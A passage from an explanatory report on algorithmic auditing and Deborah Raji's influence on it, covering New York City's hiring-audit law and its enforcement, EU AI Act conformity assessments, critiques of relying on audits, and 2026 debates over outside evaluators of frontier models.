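Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the other applicants. About one in six reports used test data instead of real applicants' results, and one auditor had generated the scores at random. Employers can also pool their data, so an audit on a company's website may contain little information about that company's own hiring.

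Gerchick and colleagues recommended that the enforcement agency keep a public collection of all audits. Raji and her co-authors had proposed a similar register in 2022, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that their proposal led to the recommendation.

### Enforcement and the 2026 picture

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations itself. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

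The review also suggests that the department missed violations that were visible from outside. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide and a weaker source than the Comptroller's own report, says that the Comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. If these figures are right, null compliance doesn't explain all of the lack of enforcement.

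Timko and Schmidt say the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement. In January 2026 DLA Piper warned employers to prepare for closer scrutiny, and in August Cunningham and Witt (2026), two employment lawyers, were still highlighting the Comptroller's findings. These promises and warnings don't show that more employers now comply.

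Raji's work reached some of the people who carry out audits under New York City's Local Law 144. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who publish these audits, cites *Who Audits the Auditors?*. Her documented role is in the debate about the law rather than its drafting, and the council passed it before either of her policy papers appeared. The city finished its rules after the papers came out, but showing that she influenced them would require testimony, official citations or borrowed wording.

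### Who checks AI systems in the EU

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider, usually the developer, puts a high-risk AI system on the market. Article 43 determines who carries it out.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices | The outside body that checks the product |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official EU standards or specifications; otherwise an outside body |
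| Systems for other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |

A hiring tool therefore needs an independent auditor in New York but only its provider's own assessment in the EU. But the EU assessment covers much more. The provider must check its quality management and technical documentation against requirements on matters such as risk, data, accuracy and human oversight, whereas a New York auditor can satisfy the law with a table of selection rates and impact ratios.

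The Act calls the outside assessors "notified bodies". A national authority must approve them, and they must be independent of the provider and technically competent. They can examine training data and test the system themselves. This meets two of the 2022 paper's main demands, auditor access and professional standards. But the provider can usually choose which notified body to hire, so the conflict of interest that Raji and her co-authors warned about remains.

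Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so readers cannot tell from the 2024 text alone which duties apply in December 2026.

### Does the AI Act create an audit ecosystem?

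Mökander and colleagues had argued that EU rules effectively create an ecosystem for auditing AI. David Hartmann and three co-authors dispute this in *Addressing the regulatory gap*. They define an audit ecosystem as an open and changing community of different kinds of auditors who work independently but share information. It should provide both compliance (checking a system against rules) and oversight (discovering what the system does).

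Hartmann and his co-authors argue that self-assessment can achieve compliance at best. Companies have little reason to look for faults that would keep a product off the market, and they can learn to satisfy a fixed standard without making the product safer. Official standards also take years to write, so they may not cover new technology. Hartmann and his co-authors cite Wirecard, a German payments company whose hired auditors repeatedly missed a fraud that journalists later exposed.

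Researchers, journalists and campaign groups could provide the missing oversight, but the AI Act gives them no right to obtain data or test a system. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms. Hartmann and his co-authors want a similar right for high-risk AI systems, extended to journalists and campaign groups. They also want legal protection for auditors and publication of audit results.

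Part of the disagreement with Mökander is about the word "ecosystem". Hartmann and his co-authors include diverse outside auditors in their definition, so a law that gives such auditors no role is bound to fall short of it. They also make a practical point about access that doesn't depend on the definition. They acknowledge that black-box audits such as *Gender Shades* have found serious faults, but outsiders usually can't run one on software that a government uses to assess benefit claims.

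The paper bases its definition of an audit partly on Raji's and uses the five features from *Outsider Oversight* to compare types of audit. It also discusses four recommendations from *Who Audits the Auditors?* and argues that some of them will work only if outside auditors are involved. This is clear evidence that her work influenced the European debate, but the paper is an academic criticism of the Act and doesn't show that she influenced the people who wrote the law.

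The Act's contents don't suggest such influence either. The Commission's 2021 proposal already left most assessments of the listed uses to providers, and the final Act kept this approach even though Raji and others had criticised reliance on internal checks. As with New York's law, she has a documented role in the debate over the Act but not in its drafting. The Digital Services Act matches her criticisms slightly more closely. Raji and colleagues had objected that the Commission's draft let platforms choose and pay their own auditors. The final law still allows this, but it adds rules on conflicts of interest and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same platform. Hartmann and his co-authors say that legislators made additions to address concerns about auditors' dependence on platforms, but don't attribute these to Raji.

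## What do critics say about relying on audits, and how has she replied?

Raji and her co-authors have criticised weak audit laws because they want stronger ones. Some other researchers doubt that governments should rely so heavily on audits, or think that auditors overlook what matters most. Four such critiques appeared between 2022 and 2026. Raji doesn't appear to have replied directly to any of them, but she has discussed the same problems in interviews and joint papers, some of which predate the critiques.

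### Audits in place of rules

In *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), the AI Now Institute argued that audits put most of the burden of holding companies to account on the people with the fewest resources. Its larger complaint was that audits replace bright-line rules, which forbid a practice outright. An audit requirement only obliges a company to inspect and document the practice, and a rich company can treat that as a cost of doing business. New York's hiring law works much like this, since it sets no minimum impact ratio. AI Now also quoted Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who think research on algorithmic fairness keeps people from asking whether a system would be just even if it did its task perfectly.

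As evidence, AI Now noted that the industry is comfortable with audits. A vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing in 2022 that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and that business supported voluntary frameworks. Seven large technology companies had publicised their own internal audit tools. Two of them, Twitter and Microsoft, had dissolved AI ethics teams by spring 2023.

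AI Now adopted the three-party classification from Raji's paper *Who Audits the Auditors?*, but it used other work of hers as a sign that companies were taking over the field. Its list of company initiatives cites press coverage of SMACTR, the internal audit procedure that Raji helped design, as the example for Google.

The institute did see value in some audits. It credited outside audits such as *Gender Shades* with energising campaigns against harmful AI. It also viewed narrow inspections by regulators more favourably, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago, which checked an algorithm against a clear legal standard.

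Raji shares the concern about resources but would respond by strengthening outside auditors. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, an article about giving them access to companies' systems, she says third-party audits "provide concrete evidence focused on the concerns of an affected population". She suggests the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could help implement the proposal.

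Raji has moved closer to AI Now's position on what audits displace. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, including Raji as last author, warn that internal audits may rule out stronger remedies, such as abolishing a system or forcing a company to give up what it gained through misconduct. They conclude that external audits are as important as internal ones.

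AI Now's evidence shows that companies prefer audits to bans, but it doesn't show that any legislature gave up a ban because it had an audit law. Audits sometimes help bring about bans. Birhane and colleagues list moratoriums and abolished systems among the results of audits by campaign groups.

### The market for audits

In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) asked who was likely to supply the audits required under the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, which both regulate online platforms. They compared the two laws and reviewed companies' submissions to public consultations and the services that auditors advertised.

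Terzis and colleagues expect the traditional audit firms to have a strong position in the market. Both laws require platforms to assess the risks of their algorithms but leave the method largely open, so auditors decide what an audit involves. According to AI Now, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods where the Digital Services Act specified none. Terzis and colleagues fear that these firms will reduce ambitious research methods to a standard product, or that the methods will be lost through subcontracting and tight deadlines.

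Terzis and colleagues follow the wording of the laws rather than the division into three parties, so their labels differ. They count an audit by a firm that the platform hires as external, whereas Raji and her 2024 co-authors would call the same firm an internal auditor. The European law also lets "vetted researchers" ask the largest platforms for data for a particular project. Terzis and colleagues describe this as a form of "outsider oversight", which is also the title of Raji's 2022 paper. The UK law had no equivalent when they wrote and only required the regulator, Ofcom, to report on researchers' access to data.

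Their paper is a forecast based on legal texts, consultation papers and marketing, not on finished audits. The forecast is plausible, since auditors under New York's law have also struggled to stay independent of their clients.

The remedies that Raji and her co-authors proposed in 2022, such as having a regulator choose the auditor, would make auditors less dependent on their clients, but they wouldn't stop a few firms from dominating. A regulator that assigns auditors at random could still be choosing among the same four companies if nobody else qualifies. Accreditation could even help the incumbents, because large firms can most easily afford to meet the requirements.

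Her later work documents some of the same problems. Birhane and colleagues found little public information about what consultants and commercial law firms do in their audits, or what changes afterwards. One law firm, Luminos.Law, markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential". They also give more detail on ORCAA's audit of HireVue. HireVue chose the scope, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results. That comes close to audit washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system or company look accountable.

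### An audit with missing records

*Feeling fixes* (Keyes and Austin, 2022) describes the difficulties of a real audit. Keyes and Austin examined the HRT Transgender Dataset, which contains more than a million images of 38 transgender people. Researchers at a University of North Carolina, Wilmington, laboratory took the images from YouTube videos in which people recorded the effects of hormone replacement therapy (HRT). They wanted facial recognition to keep identifying people as their faces changed. The laboratory's leader, Karl Ricanek, had suggested that terrorists might take hormones to get across the US border.

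Keyes and Austin, who are both trans, searched archived web pages and followed the links to the original videos. They used the state's public records law to obtain about 90 emails from 2013 to 2017. They also kept journals of their reactions throughout.

The emails and links contradicted much of what the laboratory had told the public:

| What the laboratory had said | What Keyes and Austin found |
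|---|---|
| The videos had licences that allowed reuse | None of the videos they could identify had such a licence |
| The researchers had contacted the people in the videos | No record of any contact, and a 2015 email indicating that the subjects had not consented in writing |
| It shared only links to the videos and stopped in 2014 | Other researchers received access as late as 2017, and the dataset was still online without a password in April 2021 |

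The university had not considered the project eligible for ethics review. It had only fragments of email from before 2014 because it had changed computer systems. Ricanek did not answer the two researchers' questions.

Keyes and Austin wrote the paper as a contribution to the debate on internal audits, but their own audit was external in Raji's terms, because they had no connection to the laboratory. They also didn't follow SMACTR, so their study can't show whether it works. They discussed the SMACTR paper and disputed its picture of audits as "meticulous and methodical", but they took their own method from autoethnography, in which researchers study their own experience, and from feminist research on social media. Their stated aim was "not to critique but to complicate" the proposals for internal audits.

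It does raise two problems for the procedure. SMACTR's designers assumed that a system stays within one organisation from idea to release, but this dataset passed from YouTube users to a university and then to other researchers. They also asked auditors to consult marginalised groups, but did not consider how the work might affect those people. Keyes and Austin found it disturbing to see that videos trans people had made to help each other had become material for surveillance.

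Some of the findings support SMACTR's approach. Its auditors check for missing documents while a product is still in development, and such early checks might have preserved the records that the university lacked. But a form describing where the images came from would have helped only if the laboratory had filled it in honestly.

Raji has since become more openly sceptical of internal audits, although for different reasons. Her time at Google had already convinced her of the need for outside audits. In the 2024 paper, Birhane, Raji and their co-authors warn that internal auditors have conflicts of interest and may face retaliation or censorship from their employer. These auditors may also fail to persuade colleagues to act on the results, or narrow the audit until it means little. The paper notes that when academics and large technology companies write together, they usually study the company's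 own systems and rarely call for systemic change. However, it says one such study may have contributed to tighter limits on apps' access to data in Google's Play Store.

These warnings are about power within a company and don't address the emotional toll on auditors. The paper partly responds to the criticism about datasets that pass between organisations by calling for more studies that look beyond a single product to everyone who builds it or is affected by it.

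### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

An auditor can also do everything properly and still approve a system that serves a bad purpose. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) illustrates this with an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm scored patients by their predicted cost, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Because health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with similar illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

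The software predicted cost well, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy might have passed it. Ragnedda and Ruiu call the wider danger "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an auditor certifies that the system meets the target. The choice then looks neutral, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

Their remedy is to add four questions to existing audits and impact assessments:

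- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who benefits, and who bears the cost of errors?
- Who can challenge a decision and get it corrected?

Under the EU AI Act, some organisations will have to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, although the EU has postponed this duty while it completes standards and guidance. The Act encourages these organisations to involve the affected groups only "where appropriate". Ragnedda and Ruiu want to make involving them mandatory for important public uses.

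The health example is less damaging to audits than it first appears. Outside researchers found the fault by comparing the product's scores with how ill the patients were. An auditor can catch a bad proxy by testing a system against a standard other than its own target. It is much harder for an audit to settle whether a government should automate welfare investigations at all. An auditor can record who made that decision but has no authority to overturn it, so Ragnedda and Ruiu would give affected communities a say before a system goes into use.

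Raji made a similar complaint years earlier, while she was a fellow at AI Now. In the AI Now Institute's *skewed grading algorithms fuel backlash beyond the classroom*, an item about automated grading, she says that people who want a technical solution hold too tightly to statistical formulas. She says they treat even well-founded objections as a call for small fixes, when they should reconsider whether the system is fit for its purpose. She was not replying to Ragnedda and Ruiu.

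Her auditing work, though, supports a narrow focus. Birhane and colleagues found that audits with a specific target and specific demands were more likely to get results, and cited *Actionable Auditing* as evidence. They acknowledged that a narrow scope can hide wider problems and advised auditors to be specific without losing sight of the whole. This is sensible, but an auditor with little time or money will often have to choose between a specific target and a broader view.

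### How often do audits lead to accountability?

In the 2024 paper subtitled "The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability", Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and the work of six other kinds of auditor. They concluded that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors want, but didn't give a success rate.

The review reflected poorly on academics. Most of their studies measured bias or errors, and few included demands for concrete change. Among studies that tested a product, model or algorithm, only 14% had the word "accountability" in their abstracts. Journalists' audits had the greatest effect. The cases below come from the review.

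| Auditor | Subject | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Facebook's targeting of housing adverts | The US Department of Justice made Facebook stop using one of its targeting tools |
| ACLU, a civil liberties group | An Idaho algorithm that cut support for people with developmental disabilities | A court blocked the cuts |
| Foxglove, a campaigning law firm | A UK algorithm for sorting visa applications | The Home Office stopped using it |
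| The UK's data protection regulator | TikTok's use of children's data | The regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million |
| ORCAA, a hired consultancy | HireVue's hiring tools | HireVue announced changes, but only after a campaign group complained to the Federal Trade Commission |
| Academics | 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset for training AI | Its creators withdrew it |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the academics. The researchers searched whole conference proceedings for academic studies, but represented journalism with two of its most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup. News organisations also tend to publicise the effects of their work, while an academic study may take years to have an effect, and even *Gender Shades* had no obvious impact on the day it appeared.

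In most of the cases in the table, someone with legal power intervened, or a campaigner asked them to. Birhane and colleagues concluded that whether an auditor is inside or outside the company matters less than what the auditor chooses to target, how broad the audit is and how the auditor communicates the results. This conclusion is in tension with their own evidence on consultants, whose clients can control all three.

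Ojewale and colleagues' study of audit tools helps to explain why so many auditors stop at measurement. The researchers collected 390 tools, including software, checklists and databases of incidents, and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. Many of the tools help auditors to set standards and evaluate systems, but far fewer help them to discover harms (only 45 of the 390), communicate results or campaign for change. Practitioners often adapted existing tools or built their own, and had trouble getting reliable data. The researchers found interviewees mainly through their professional networks in North America and Europe, so auditors elsewhere may well have even fewer resources.

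Both papers concede the critics' central point. Ojewale and colleagues write that evaluation alone can't make companies answer for their systems, and Birhane and colleagues supply much of the evidence. Raji and her co-authors differ from AI Now on what to do about it. They want legal protection for outside auditors, better access to data and more serious consequences for companies that do badly, while AI Now wants policymakers to stop treating audits as the main answer. The court orders and fines in the table suggest that audits work best alongside enforceable rules, which both sides could accept. But neither paper tests whether audit laws take the place of bans, so AI Now's main worry remains unanswered.

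### Outside testing of frontier models

In late 2026 much of the argument about audits concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would place evaluators inside the companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers can't change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools". In CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), she and two colleagues cite New York's hiring law as an audit requirement too narrow to change much. It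 is unclear who would vet the evaluators. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require them to be licensed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). California has gone further, with new laws that set standards for verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But several current schemes would still let developers choose and pay whoever certifies them, a flaw that LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises and that Raji and her co-authors warned about in 2022. Raji doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 proposals. The closest thing to a position is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which she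 helped write and edit as part of a large group. A draft of the report recommended independent outside evaluation of advanced models, according to LAist, but she was not a lead writer, so it is weak evidence of her own view.
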